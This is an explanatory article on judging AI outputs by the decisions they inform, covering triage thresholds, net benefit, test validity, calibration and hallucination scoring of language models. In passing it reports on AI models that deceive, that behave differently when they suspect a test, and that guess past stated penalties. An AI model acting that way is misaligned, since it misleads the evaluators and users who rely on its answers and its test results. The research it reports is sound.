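# Judging AI outputs by the decisions they feed

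## What it means to judge an output by its use

AI evaluation means testing how well AI systems work and how far people can rely on them. Usually a tester runs the system on cases with known answers, counts the mistakes and compares the count with a pass mark. Judging an output by its use means choosing that pass mark to suit the downstream decision, which is whatever action a person, an institution or a machine will take based on the output.

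Two hospitals might use the same software to flag brain scans for a suspected blocked artery. In the first, a flag moves the scan up the reading queue, so a radiologist opens it after five minutes instead of fifty. In the second, a doctor starts treatment on the flag alone. A false alarm makes a few other patients wait slightly longer in the first hospital, but in the second it exposes a healthy person to a treatment that carries its own risks. The example is based on real stroke software, which US regulators cleared for prioritizing scans in the queue. Some doctors came to read its flags as diagnoses.

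The US rule for such queue-sorting software already takes its use into account. According to FindLaw's copy of the federal regulation, *Radiological computer aided triage and notification software*, the maker must test both the accuracy of the underlying algorithm and how well the product sorts the queue, for instance whether clinicians get to urgent images sooner.

### Model, output and decision

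Evaluating a model that flags medical scans means measuring how often it errs over thousands of them, while evaluating one of its outputs means checking whether the flag on a single scan is right. Evaluating the decision means finding out whether patients did better because somebody acted on the flag, which depends on the doctors and the treatment as much as on the software.

Radiologists have a scale for this, which Fryback and Thornbury proposed in 1991. It starts with technical feasibility and stand-alone accuracy. Higher levels ask whether radiologists diagnose better with the tool, whether treatment changes, whether patients benefit, and whether society gets its money's worth. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, sorted the published evidence for 173 AI products certified for sale in Europe as of March 2023. Two thirds of the products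 had some peer-reviewed evidence. Only 31% had any from the third level up, so for most products a buyer could find no published study of what happens once a radiologist works with the output. (Makers also give regulators clinical evidence, but the public can't see it.)

*Diagnostic Excellence, Imaging Stewardship, and Re-establishing the Value Proposition in Radiology* points out that imaging researchers tend to assume that a more accurate test helps patients, and that this assumption is often wrong. Studies closer to treatment are slightly more likely to measure more than accuracy. Of the 26 studies of treatment decisions and planning that *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviewed, four judged the AI by what happened to patients in real care.

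A system's *intended use* is the purpose, users and setting for which a developer offers it or a regulator clears it. The *context of use* is narrower and consists of the question the output helps to answer and its role beside other evidence. *Triage* means using an output to order or select cases for further examination, while every consequential decision still rests on other evidence. A *final decision* is a consequential action that somebody takes based on the output without a further independent check. *Drift of use* is a change in what people use an output for after testing or approval, whether or not the system changes.

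Triage can become a final decision without anyone deciding that it should. In *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026) describe a publicly owned rail operator that wants software to rank applicants for safety-critical controller jobs. Officially, the software is only meant to rank applicants before the interview and support the staff who screen applications. Holmes and colleagues note that reviewers may default to the top-ranked candidates, especially under a heavy workload. Suppose 400 people apply and the staff have time to read 30 applications. The other 370 are then rejected because of their rank, although the policy still describes the ranking as an aid. Similarly, the scan queue is triage only as long as a radiologist eventually reads every scan.

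### The arithmetic of a flag

Suppose 100 patients have a scan and 10 of them have a blocked artery. The *prevalence* of blockages is then 10%. The software flags 9 of those 10 patients, so its *sensitivity*, the share of patients with a blockage that it flags, is 90%. It also flags 9 of the 90 patients without a blockage. It does not flag the other 81, so its *specificity*, the share of patients without a blockage that it does not flag, is also 90%.

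A doctor holding a flagged scan wants a different number. There are 18 flags and 9 of them are right, so the chance that a flagged patient is really ill is one in two. This is the *positive predictive value*. (The negative predictive value, the chance that an unflagged patient is really healthy, is 81 in 82.)

Predictive value depends on prevalence. If an outpatient clinic uses the same software, only 10 in 1,000 of its patients have a blockage, and sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the software still catches 9 of the 10. It also still flags a tenth of the 990 patients without a blockage, which is 99 people. So only 9 of its 108 flags are correct, or one in twelve.

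Whether one in two is good enough depends on the *decision threshold*, the probability above which acting is better than not acting. This threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is relative to the other. In the reading queue, if leaving an ill patient to wait is nine times as bad as moving a healthy one up, then moving a scan up is better whenever the chance of a blockage is above one in ten. At exactly one in ten, the benefit to the one ill patient equals the combined harm of moving up nine healthy ones. The emergency flag, at one in two, is well above this threshold.

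If treating a healthy person does four times the harm of leaving an ill one untreated until a radiologist has looked, treatment is justified only when the chance of illness is at least four in five. The same flag falls well short of that threshold. In the outpatient clinic, where only one flagged patient in twelve is ill, it doesn't even justify moving the patient up the queue. These harm ratios are invented, and any hospital would argue about the real ones, but every pass mark implies some ratio, even if the people who set it never thought about one. Net benefit combines the two kinds of outcome into a single score per case examined by weighting false positives by their relative harm and subtracting them from true positives.

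Triage can also harm patients. The one ill patient the software missed may be behind nine healthy people it moved up the queue, and may wait longer than without the software.

Many systems give a percentage instead of a flag, which makes *calibration* matter. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Of 100 scans that the software scores at 80%, about 80 should turn out to show a blockage. If only 50 do, the software is overconfident. That might not affect the queue, since sorting needs only the right order, and a system that inflates every score can still put the sickest patients first. But it would seriously undermine a rule to treat everyone who scores above 80%, so the properties worth testing depend on how the output is used.

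### Validity in educational testing

People who design school and psychological tests worked through much of this decades ago, under the name of validity. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick argued that validity is a property of what the scores mean and of the actions people base on them, not of the test itself, and that both need to be supported by evidence in each new setting.

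The 2014 *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the profession's joint rulebook, makes the same point. Its first chapter, *Validity*, describes a mathematics test that a school might use to place students in a course, to award a diploma, or to report scores to a college admissions office. Placement assumes that the student will benefit from the course. A diploma assumes that the student has mastered a set curriculum, and admission assumes that the student will cope with college work. A student can easily meet one of these assumptions and not another. According to the chapter, evidence that the test works for placement "does not permit inferring validity for other purposes".

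Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, recast validation as an argument in which each step needs support, and more ambitious claims need more of it. Kane also argued that validating an interpretation does not validate a use based on it, and that rejecting a use need not discredit the interpretation. Both points apply to the scan. It can be true that a flagged patient has an even chance of a blockage, even though treating everyone the software flags is indefensible.

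The *Standards* make the developer responsible for producing evidence for the uses it intends, while a user who wants a different use has to supply the evidence for it. But a buyer of AI may not be free to gather that evidence. In *The Law of Evaluation*, Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) describe a prominent law school whose draft licence for a generative AI platform prohibited any "test or review" of the system. The clause was removed only after last-minute negotiations.

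Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* (2015), disagrees with those in the field who merge meaning and use. He argues that what a score means and whether anyone should act on it are separate questions that need separate evidence. A biology exam may match the curriculum perfectly, but that doesn't show that a school should withhold diplomas from those who fail it. Nor would evidence that the exam keeps more students in school show that it measures biology. Cizek borrows a medical example from Mehrens, in which the accuracy of a raised PSA reading (a blood test) as a sign of prostate cancer is a separate question from the consequences of any treatment that follows.

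Cizek has a point about the evidence, since sensitivity and specificity don't change because a doctor decides to treat. But the dissent gives little support to using a single pass mark for all purposes, because Cizek too wants a separate justification for every intended use. Most of the disagreement is over whether to call that justification "validation".

### From test scores to AI benchmarks

A benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which developers compare models, is a test in Messick's sense, and people are similarly tempted to read too much into its results. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) separates the measurement (15 of 20 olympiad problems correct) from the evaluation that interprets it (good at competition algebra) and from the final claim (reasons like a human expert). Good olympiad results are reasonable evidence that a model can do textbook linear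 algebra, but much weaker evidence of expert-level mathematical reasoning. The paper argues that the burden of proof should grow with the gap between the evidence and the claim. It adds that even when a property is measured perfectly, the claim may still be invalid if the pass mark ignores the consequences of misclassification.

Under their framework, a flawed benchmark that fails to capture reasoning can still support a narrower claim, and they think it's hopeless to build a tailored evaluation for every possible claim.

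*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) examines what goes wrong when people combine several sound studies into one argument. Suppose a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when the test supplies the relevant texts. In a separate study, lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from a product that searches for its own sources. Together, these results don't show that lawyer-reviewed memos from such a product are reliable, because the benchmark didn't test searching and the lawyers were checking for invented citations, not missing cases. If the product overlooks a controlling case in 20% of requests, one memo in five will be defective even though both studies are correct.

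An inference that combines studies can fail even when the studies match. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of defects on average, but the systems with the best benchmark scores make mostly errors of omission, which are hard to spot. Reviewers would then catch the smallest share of defects in those systems.

Reynolds suggests that a law firm can skip the chain. It can sample its own requests, run them through the whole process, including the lawyers, and count the defects in the finished memos. The results would justify a policy for that firm, those kinds of request and that version of the product, but would give other firms little information.

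### Two positions

One position holds that passing a test means nothing until someone specifies how the output will be used. The simplest argument for it is the flag that was good enough for the queue but a bad basis for treatment decisions. The testing profession's standards are the most established statement of the underlying idea.

The opposing view is that a system should meet a standard that holds for any use, because people pass outputs on and use them in new ways. The recruiters who stop reading after 30 names are one argument for this view. Another is the observation in *Actual Interpretations and Use of Scores as Aspects of Validity* that writers on validity have dealt mostly with the uses that test developers intended. A general-purpose model also has no single intended use to test against, because its developer offers it for many tasks.

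Safety research adds a further reason. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) applies the framework of Salaudeen and colleagues to evidence that people could lose control of AI agents. It examines whether each evaluation measures the right property, covers it fully and gives results that hold in other settings. It sets aside two other questions in the framework: whether scores agree with an accepted outside standard, and what happens when people act on the scores. The second is the closest to use. Setting it aside fits the subject, because a disposition such as a tendency to deceive may show up whether the model is summarising a contract or writing code.

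A standard for any use needs a property that carries over from one use to the next. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues that identifying a general ability such as reasoning would require a tested web of relations between that ability, other abilities and observable behaviour. It concedes that building the web is the hard part, and Salaudeen and colleagues say that an explicit one for AI is still missing.

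A single standard for all uses is also hard to set. If it has to be safe for the most dangerous use, the scan software needs to be right four times in five, and a hospital that only wanted to sort its queue loses a tool that got nine ill patients seen sooner. If the standard is lower, it doesn't fit any particular use. Naming the use avoids this problem but creates another, because the named use is a prediction about what busy people will do with the output.

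## How the cost of errors sets the pass mark

The invented harm ratios for the stroke software gave thresholds of one in ten for moving a scan up the queue and four in five for treating. The rule behind both is short. Let p be the probability that a case is positive (that the patient is ill, say), F the harm of acting on a negative case, and M the harm of missing a positive one. Acting risks an expected harm of (1 − p) × F, and holding back risks p × M. Acting is therefore better when

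p × M > (1 − p) × F

which rearranges to p > t, where t = F / (F + M).

The threshold t depends only on the ratio of the harm of a false alarm (F) to the harm of a miss (M), which equals the odds t/(1 − t). A threshold of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, so acting at 5% means treating a miss as 19 times as bad as a false alarm. Acting at 50% means treating the two errors as equally bad.

These harms have no standard values, so doctors often infer the ratio from the threshold they would accept. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, describe a doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one aggressive prostate cancer. That doctor's threshold is 10%, which implies that a missed cancer is nine times as bad as a needless biopsy. Sometimes doctors can calculate the threshold from treatment data. Suppose a drug cuts the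 risk of a heart attack by a tenth but gives 1% of patients a side effect that is just as bad. Its benefit equals its harm for patients whose risk is 10%. If it cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%. A more effective drug therefore lowers the threshold for selecting patients, even if the model that predicts their risk is unchanged.

### Net benefit

A threshold tells a doctor what to do with one probability. To judge a flag over many cases, Vickers and his collaborators use net benefit:

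net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

Here TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives and n is the number of cases. The last factor is an exchange rate, which Vickers and colleagues compare to the one a wine importer needs to subtract costs in euros from income in dollars. The result is in units of true positives, so a net benefit of 0.07 is equivalent to finding 7 ill patients in every 100 with no false alarms. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* traces the idea back to a formula by Peirce, who gave each correct alarm a profit and each false one a loss.

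Two alternatives to a flag need no software. Acting on no one has a net benefit of zero. Acting on everyone catches every positive case, but the harm of acting on every negative case reduces the net benefit.

The stroke flag has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. In 1,000 cases, 100 of them positive, it correctly flags 90 of the positive cases and misses 10. It also wrongly flags 90 of the 900 negative cases and correctly leaves the other 810 unflagged.

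| Threshold t | Harm of a miss, in false alarms | Net benefit of the flag | Acting on everyone | Acting on no one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19 | 0.085 | 0.053 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 9 | 0.080 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 4 | 0.068 | −0.125 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 0.80 | ¼ | −0.27 | −3.5 | 0 |

At 0.05, the action might be a second look by a specialist. Compared with reviewing everyone, using the flag avoids 810 needless reviews but misses 10 ill patients. Each missed patient counts as much as 19 needless reviews, so the net benefit equals avoiding 620 of them. At 0.5, the 90 false alarms cancel the 90 true ones, so the flag has no net benefit. At 0.8, the action is a risky treatment. Only 100 people in the group are ill, but following the flag does net harm equal to the benefit of 270 correct treatments.

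The predictive values set the range of t in which the flag is useful. The flag beats doing nothing when t is below the chance that a flagged case is positive, which is one in two. It beats acting on everyone when t is above the chance that an unflagged case is positive, which is 10 in 820, or about 1.2%. Outside that range, a hospital does better to ignore the flag.

Decision curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006, plots net benefit against the threshold because reasonable people have different thresholds. In the prostate example, a patient with school-age children may want a biopsy even at a very low risk, while an older patient who dislikes invasive procedures may not. Vickers and colleagues stop their curve at 20% because they think it unreasonable to require a higher risk before accepting a biopsy. Their hypothetical prediction model has the highest net benefit over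 almost the whole range, but a patient whose threshold is below 2 or 3% should have the biopsy without using the model.

The action that follows a flag can also determine the range of thresholds in advance. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* plots thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95 but interprets only those up to 0.30, because a flag leads to an expert review or a confirmatory tissue test.

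### The same flag in a new population

In the outpatient clinic, the flag raises 9 true alarms and 99 false ones per 1,000 patients. Its net benefit at a threshold of 0.1 drops from 0.080 to −0.002, which is slightly worse than flagging no one.

In a specialist ward where 500 in 1,000 patients are ill, the flag raises 450 true alarms and 50 false ones. Its net benefit at 0.8 is +0.25, so treating on the flag alone, which could not be justified before, is now the best of the three options. But the flag is no longer useful for deciding who gets a second look. At 0.05 its net benefit is 0.447, compared with 0.474 for reviewing everyone, because even an unflagged patient on this ward has a one in ten chance of being ill.

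Both verdicts reversed without any change to the software. The calculation is also optimistic, since it assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same in the new population. They often change, for instance when the new patients have milder disease.

### When places are limited

Net benefit assumes that each case can be decided separately. A reading queue only roughly fits this assumption, because moving one scan forward pushes others back. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) treats filling a fixed number of places as a different kind of problem.

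Suppose there are K places and P positive cases. K − TP places go to negative cases, and P − TP positive cases get no place. If each wasted place costs c and each miss costs 1 − c, the total cost is

c(K − TP) + (1 − c)(P − TP) = cK + (1 − c)P − TP

The first two terms are the same for every model, so the best model is the one that puts the most positive cases into the K places, whatever the errors cost. For the rail operator whose staff can read 30 of 400 applications, the relative cost of errors doesn't affect which ranking software is better. It matters earlier, when the operator decides how many applications its staff should read.

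### What accuracy and the Brier score assume

Accuracy is the share of cases that a system gets right. Flores and colleagues show that it is equivalent to net benefit with the threshold fixed at one half. In the 1,000 cases, the flag is right 900 times, with 90 true alarms and 810 people correctly left unflagged. A rule that never flags anyone is also right 900 times, so the two tie at 90%, as they do in the table at t = 0.5. Someone should be indifferent between them only if they mind a false alarm exactly as much as a miss. The paper points out that in criminal sentencing, this would mean treating wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equally bad.

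Many researchers still report accuracy. Flores and colleagues used a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, and checked a handful by hand. Among papers with a yes/no classifier, about 56% at ICML, a general machine-learning conference, and 61% at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability, reported accuracy. At CHIL, which covers health, 79% reported the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Fewer than 15% of papers used the Brier score or log loss, which Flores and colleagues recommend when cases are decided separately and the threshold is uncertain. Many conference papers only compare methods, so the survey is evidence of which metrics researchers usually report, not that those choices harmed anyone.

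The AUC can also miss errors that change decisions. Vickers and colleagues point out that dividing every predicted risk by ten doesn't change the AUC, but a man with a 40% risk of aggressive cancer would hear that it is 4% and decline the biopsy.

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score implicitly assumes that users' decision thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Suppose they are, and that for a user with threshold c, a false alarm has a cost of c and a miss has a cost of 1 − c. If the software gives a healthy patient a 40% chance of illness, every user with a threshold below 0.4 acts, and the average cost across all users is 0.08. The squared error is 0.16, exactly twice as much. If the patient is ill, the users with thresholds above 0.4 fail to act, and the average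 cost is 0.18. The squared error is 0.36, again twice as much.

Flores and colleagues call this cost *regret*, meaning the excess over what perfect predictions would have cost. The Brier score is thus twice the regret averaged evenly over all cost ratios. (The theorem in their main text omits the factor of two, which appears in their proof and can't change a ranking.) Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened. It averages the same regret but puts more weight on users with extreme thresholds, which is why it punishes a confident mistake so heavily.

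Few groups of users have thresholds all the way from 0 to 1, so Flores and colleagues average only over a plausible range from a to b. They raise every prediction below a to a, lower every prediction above b to b, and compute the squared error. Then they subtract the error that perfect predictions would have after the same adjustment, and scale the result by the width of the range. The adjustment works because a doctor whose threshold is between 5% and 20% will do the same thing at a predicted risk of 30% as at 90%.

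The range of thresholds can change which model scores best. For tamoxifen, a drug some women take to prevent breast cancer, recommended risk thresholds range from 1.66% to 3%. Flores and colleagues compared four models on breast cancer data, one of them tuned to a threshold of 2%. The tuned model had by far the worst Brier score, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others. But between 1.66% and 3%, its bounded score was about 18% better than theirs.

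### The dispute over the Brier score

Flores and colleagues were answering Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), who argued in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* that clinics should not use the score to choose between tests. In their main example, cancer has spread to the lymph nodes of 20% of patients. Removing the nodes does fairly little harm, but missing the spread lets the cancer come back. One test has 95% sensitivity and 50% specificity, and the other has 50% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

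Any surgeon in this position should want the sensitive test. The specific test has the better Brier score, 0.14 against 0.41 (lower is better), because most patients are healthy and it makes fewer mistakes in total. The order is the same if each test result is scored as its predictive value instead of as 0 or 1. At a 5% threshold, however, the sensitive test has the higher net benefit, 0.169 against 0.098. Removing the nodes from every patient also has a higher net benefit than the specific test, at 0.158, though its Brier score of 0.80 is the worst of all. Assel and Vickers (2025), in *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently*, found a similar reversal with the F score, a popular machine-learning measure that combines positive predictive value and sensitivity.

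Flores and colleagues accept that averaging over every threshold is wrong for this surgeon, but reply that the average only needs limits. With thresholds limited to between 5% and 20%, the sensitive test comes out ahead by 0.12 to 0.18 on their bounded score. That seems a good answer for the two tests. Their rerun of the prediction models is less convincing, because the well-calibrated model narrowly loses to one that underestimates risk. This shouldn't happen, because the bounded score is *proper*, meaning that on average no forecast can beat the true probabilities. In the original figures from Assel and colleagues, the well-calibrated model is ahead on both the Brier score and net benefit.

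Hoessly (2026), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, argues that the score measures how close predictions are to the true risks, not whether they are useful, and that scores should be compared only within one population. In one example, a patient's true risk is 10%. A forecast of 0% has an expected Brier score of 0.1, and a forecast of 25% has a slightly worse one, 0.1125. But a doctor with a threshold of 5% should act, and only the 25% forecast leads to that decision.

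The positions differ less than the papers' titles suggest. Assel and colleagues use the Brier score in the early stages of building models, and object only to choosing clinical tools by it. They also concede that net benefit needs a range of thresholds from outside the data, and that choosing one is subjective. They reply that nobody can act on a predicted risk without a threshold anyway, which seems right. None of the three positions supports using the ordinary Brier score as a pass mark for clinical use.

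### One forecast for every decision

Theoretical computer scientists argue that if software reports trustworthy probabilities, its developer doesn't need to know how anyone will use them. The same forecast works for the doctor deciding on a second look, who compares it with 5%, and the doctor deciding on treatment, who compares it with 80%.

*Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) starts from a model that predicts whether somebody has COVID-19. The prediction might inform whether that person should go for a stroll, or whether they should work in a nursing home, and the costs of error in these two decisions are very different. The usual approach is to train a separate model for each set of costs. An *omnipredictor* is a single model whose output each user turns into an action with a simple formula, without going back to the data. Gopalan and colleagues proved that such a model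 can do almost as well as the best rule in a chosen comparison class, for every cost function in a broad family. *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond* (2026) is a recent attempt to widen that family.

Ordinary calibration isn't enough to make a predictor an omnipredictor. If 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, software that gives every patient a 10% chance of illness is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help identify who is ill. The proof relies on *multicalibration*, which requires the probabilities to match observed frequencies within a large collection of subgroups as well as overall. The guarantee is relative to a comparison class of rules, so if none of those rules is good, the omnipredictor may not be either.

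In *U-Calibration*, Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023) consider a forecaster who publishes a probability every day for users with unknown costs. They show that a good Brier score doesn't protect those users. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and the forecaster always announces either 0% or 100% and is right 80% of the time. The Brier score is 0.2, which beats the 0.25 for announcing 50% every day. But a user with a threshold of 10% earns 0.3 points a day by following these forecasts and 0.4 by following the constant 50%. This user should almost always prepare for rain, but doesn't on the days when the forecaster wrongly announces 0%. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that any single score of this type has the same problem.

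Calibration does protect users. Compared with relying on the base rate, no user can lose more than four times the forecaster's total calibration error. The *U-calibration error* is the largest such loss for any user, and Kleinberg and colleagues give a forecasting method that shrinks it about as fast as if the user's costs had been known from the start. *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration* (2026) suggests that a single prediction service could save users from running their own learning algorithms, though some might still do better with their own.

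Matching the base rate is a weak requirement, however. In an example from *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024), a forecaster announces 25% on days when it never rains and 75% on days when it always does. The U-calibration error is zero, yet somebody who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain is above 20% will carry it on every dry day. Hu and Wu propose a stricter measure, the *calibration decision loss*, which is how much the worst-affected user would gain from having the forecasts corrected to the true frequencies. If it is close to zero, every user can treat the forecasts as the true probabilities when making decisions.

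A tester can't simply measure this on a sample. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, prove that no measure can both protect every user who takes forecasts at face value and be reliably estimated from finite data. Software may give each patient a slightly different probability, such as 41.37%. The tester then sees only one outcome for each probability and has no frequency to compare it with, so even a perfect forecaster looks badly calibrated. Bairaktari and colleagues have users round the forecasts before acting, so that many patients share each number, but the guarantee then covers only users who round. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) instead limits which corrections to the forecasts the measure includes, so its guarantee covers only some kinds of error.

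A single standard can therefore cover all uses, but only as a standard for calibration. It requires a clearly defined event and someone to record later whether it happened. The forecasts must also be calibrated for the people they will be used on, and a change in prevalence can easily make them inaccurate. Each user still has to work out a threshold and stick to it. Software that reports 10% for everyone would pass the basic calibration test, so a hospital also has to check whether the forecasts have any net benefit at its own threshold.

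### Flags and free text

The developer of a yes/no flag has already applied a threshold. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* enters such results as probabilities of 1 and 0, which is fine for counting alarms. As forecasts, these probabilities would be far too confident, since half of the flagged patients in the 1,000 cases are healthy. A hospital can correct this by reading a flag as a 50% chance of disease and no flag as a 1.2% chance. The doctor with an 80% threshold then knows not to treat on the flag.

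Even so, the flag may have left out information that doctor needed. Suppose the software gave 60 of the 180 flagged patients a 90% chance of being ill, and 54 of them are. It gave the other 120 a 30% chance, and 36 of them are ill. A doctor who sees only the flag can't tell the two groups apart. At the 80% threshold, treating only the first 60 gives a net benefit of 0.054 − 0.006 × 4 = 0.03, compared with −0.27 for treating everyone flagged.

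Free text is even harder to judge, because a chatbot's paragraph about chest pain may contain no probability. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) tests text by having a reader use it to answer a question and say how likely each answer is. The text counts as calibrated if the reader's forecasts are calibrated. This is a sensible test, but the result holds for a particular kind of reader and set of questions. A cardiologist and a frightened patient may take "probably muscular" to mean quite different probabilities. A tester can avoid relying on a reader by setting a penalty for wrong answers and letting the model abstain, but then has to decide how large the penalty should be.

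## Language models told the price of a wrong answer

Most tests of language models don't penalize wrong answers. A right answer earns a point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Adam Kalai and three colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) and found that nine grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to rate replies to real users on a scale of 1 to 10, but "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair reply containing invented facts.

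The later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini has the higher accuracy, although it made nearly four times as many errors. If each right answer added one point and each wrong answer subtracted one, o4-mini would score −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini −5, both below the zero a model would get by abstaining on every question.

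### The scoring rule

The proposal is to penalize errors and tell the model the penalty. The tester picks a confidence threshold t and adds a sentence to each question saying that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. Kalai and his co-authors call a question an *open rubric* if it makes clear how the tester will score errors and abstentions.

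Suppose the model's best answer has a probability p of being right. Its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Abstaining scores 0, so answering raises the expected score only when p > t. This is the same rule a doctor uses to decide whether to act on a scan, with leaving a question unanswered corresponding to leaving a patient untreated. The average score per question is the net benefit of answering.

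A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. For 0.75, the preprint lists a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3, which is the figure in the *Nature* version. In a real test, a model that is 70% sure would gain 0.1 points on average by answering if the penalty were 2, but lose 0.2 if it were 3. The preprint's penalty would therefore reward the model for answering when its instructions were not to.

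The same rule comes in several forms. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) gives 1 − τ for a right answer, −τ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. These are Kalai's three scores multiplied by 1 − t, with τ written for t. At a threshold of 0.75, the scores 1, −3 and 0 become 0.25, −0.75 and 0. The expected score for answering becomes p − τ, so the cut-off is still τ. Adding τ to all three scores gives the version in the *Nature* experiments, where a right answer scores 1, abstaining scores τ and an error scores 0.

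All three forms rank models identically at any one threshold. Their rankings can differ when a tester averages over several thresholds, because the original form's penalty of 9 at t = 0.9 dominates the average.

Deducting marks for wrong answers is an old idea, used in Indian entrance exams and formerly in the American SAT. Researchers had also scored language models this way, but mostly without stating the penalty in the prompt. When the penalty is hidden, a low one favors models that answer readily and a high one favors cautious models, so no model is best in general unless it is always right. When the penalty is stated, the best policy is always to answer whenever confidence exceeds the threshold t set by that penalty. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* calls this *behavioral calibration*. A tester can check for it by counting right and wrong answers at several thresholds, without asking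 the model for a probability.

### Choosing the price

The preprint of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that the penalty for a wrong answer, and so the threshold t, doesn't have to match any real harm. Grading is objective as long as every question states its threshold, even if the tester picked it arbitrarily or at random. The preprint accepts that the ideal penalty might reflect the likely real-world harm of an error, but calls this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. The *Nature* version gives the example that an invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than an invented capacity limit for an elevator.

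This is a good reply for a test of skill. A hospital whose own threshold is 0.8 could use results at 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 to see whether a model adjusts its caution to a stated threshold. It would learn much less from a single score at 0.5. But the hospital still has to work out that its threshold is 0.8, and somebody has to give that number to the model.

In ordinary use hardly anyone does. Kalai and colleagues concede that tests with unstated rules are closer to real life, since users rarely specify a confidence threshold. Such tests could also measure whether a model can judge for itself how serious an error would be. (A stated scoring rule also gives away that the question is a test, which is awkward if models behave differently when they suspect one.)

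The rule also deducts the same number of points for every wrong answer. Understating an elevator's limit by one person loses as many points as overstating it by ten. The preprint acknowledges that right, wrong and "I don't know" are incomplete categories, and that the statistical ideal might be to score a model by the standards of its downstream application. So its authors don't reject judging outputs by their use, but they think benchmark makers can't do it and offer a stated threshold as the next best thing.

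### Whether models respond

In February 2026 Kalai and colleagues tested open rubrics on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered the SimpleQA questions first with no rule stated and then with thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. The researchers also tested a simple check against errors, in which the model answers twice, compares the two answers, and abstains if they disagree.

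With no rule stated, the check reduced errors but also lowered the accuracy of all four models, with Grok 4's falling from 49% to 36%. A developer who wanted the highest accuracy would drop the check. With a stated penalty of 1, it raised every model's score, with GPT-5's rising from 0.18 to 0.30. Scores also rose slightly when the stated penalty was zero, but in that case the researchers used a different check, which picks the better of the two answers and never abstains. That result shows that a model can turn caution off when told to guess, not that abstaining is harmless under accuracy grading.

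Stating the rule helped even without the check. With a one-point penalty for errors, Grok 4 scored 0.02 when the penalty wasn't stated and 0.22 when it was. GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18. In all cases but one, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so each would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

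Other researchers found that models barely responded to stated penalties. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a test called RiskEval on ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields). The stated penalty for a wrong answer went as high as 100, at which point a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. GPT-5-mini's stated confidence on Humanity's Last Exam averaged about 67%, but it and the other models still answered almost every question.

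The prompt may have encouraged this, since the models were asked for their "best answer". A second version, with instructions to decide based on confidence and abstain if it was too low, made almost no difference.

Stated confidence didn't change with the penalty either, which is as it should be, because the price of an error doesn't affect the chance of making one. So Wang and colleagues took the decision away from the model. They compared each stated confidence with the threshold themselves and discarded the answers that fell short. On Humanity's Last Exam, at penalties of 10 and above, this raised GPT-5-mini's average score from −0.54 to −0.09 and Gemini 3 Flash's from −0.52 to −0.17. (They divide scores by one plus the penalty, which gives the 1 − τ, −τ, 0 scale.)

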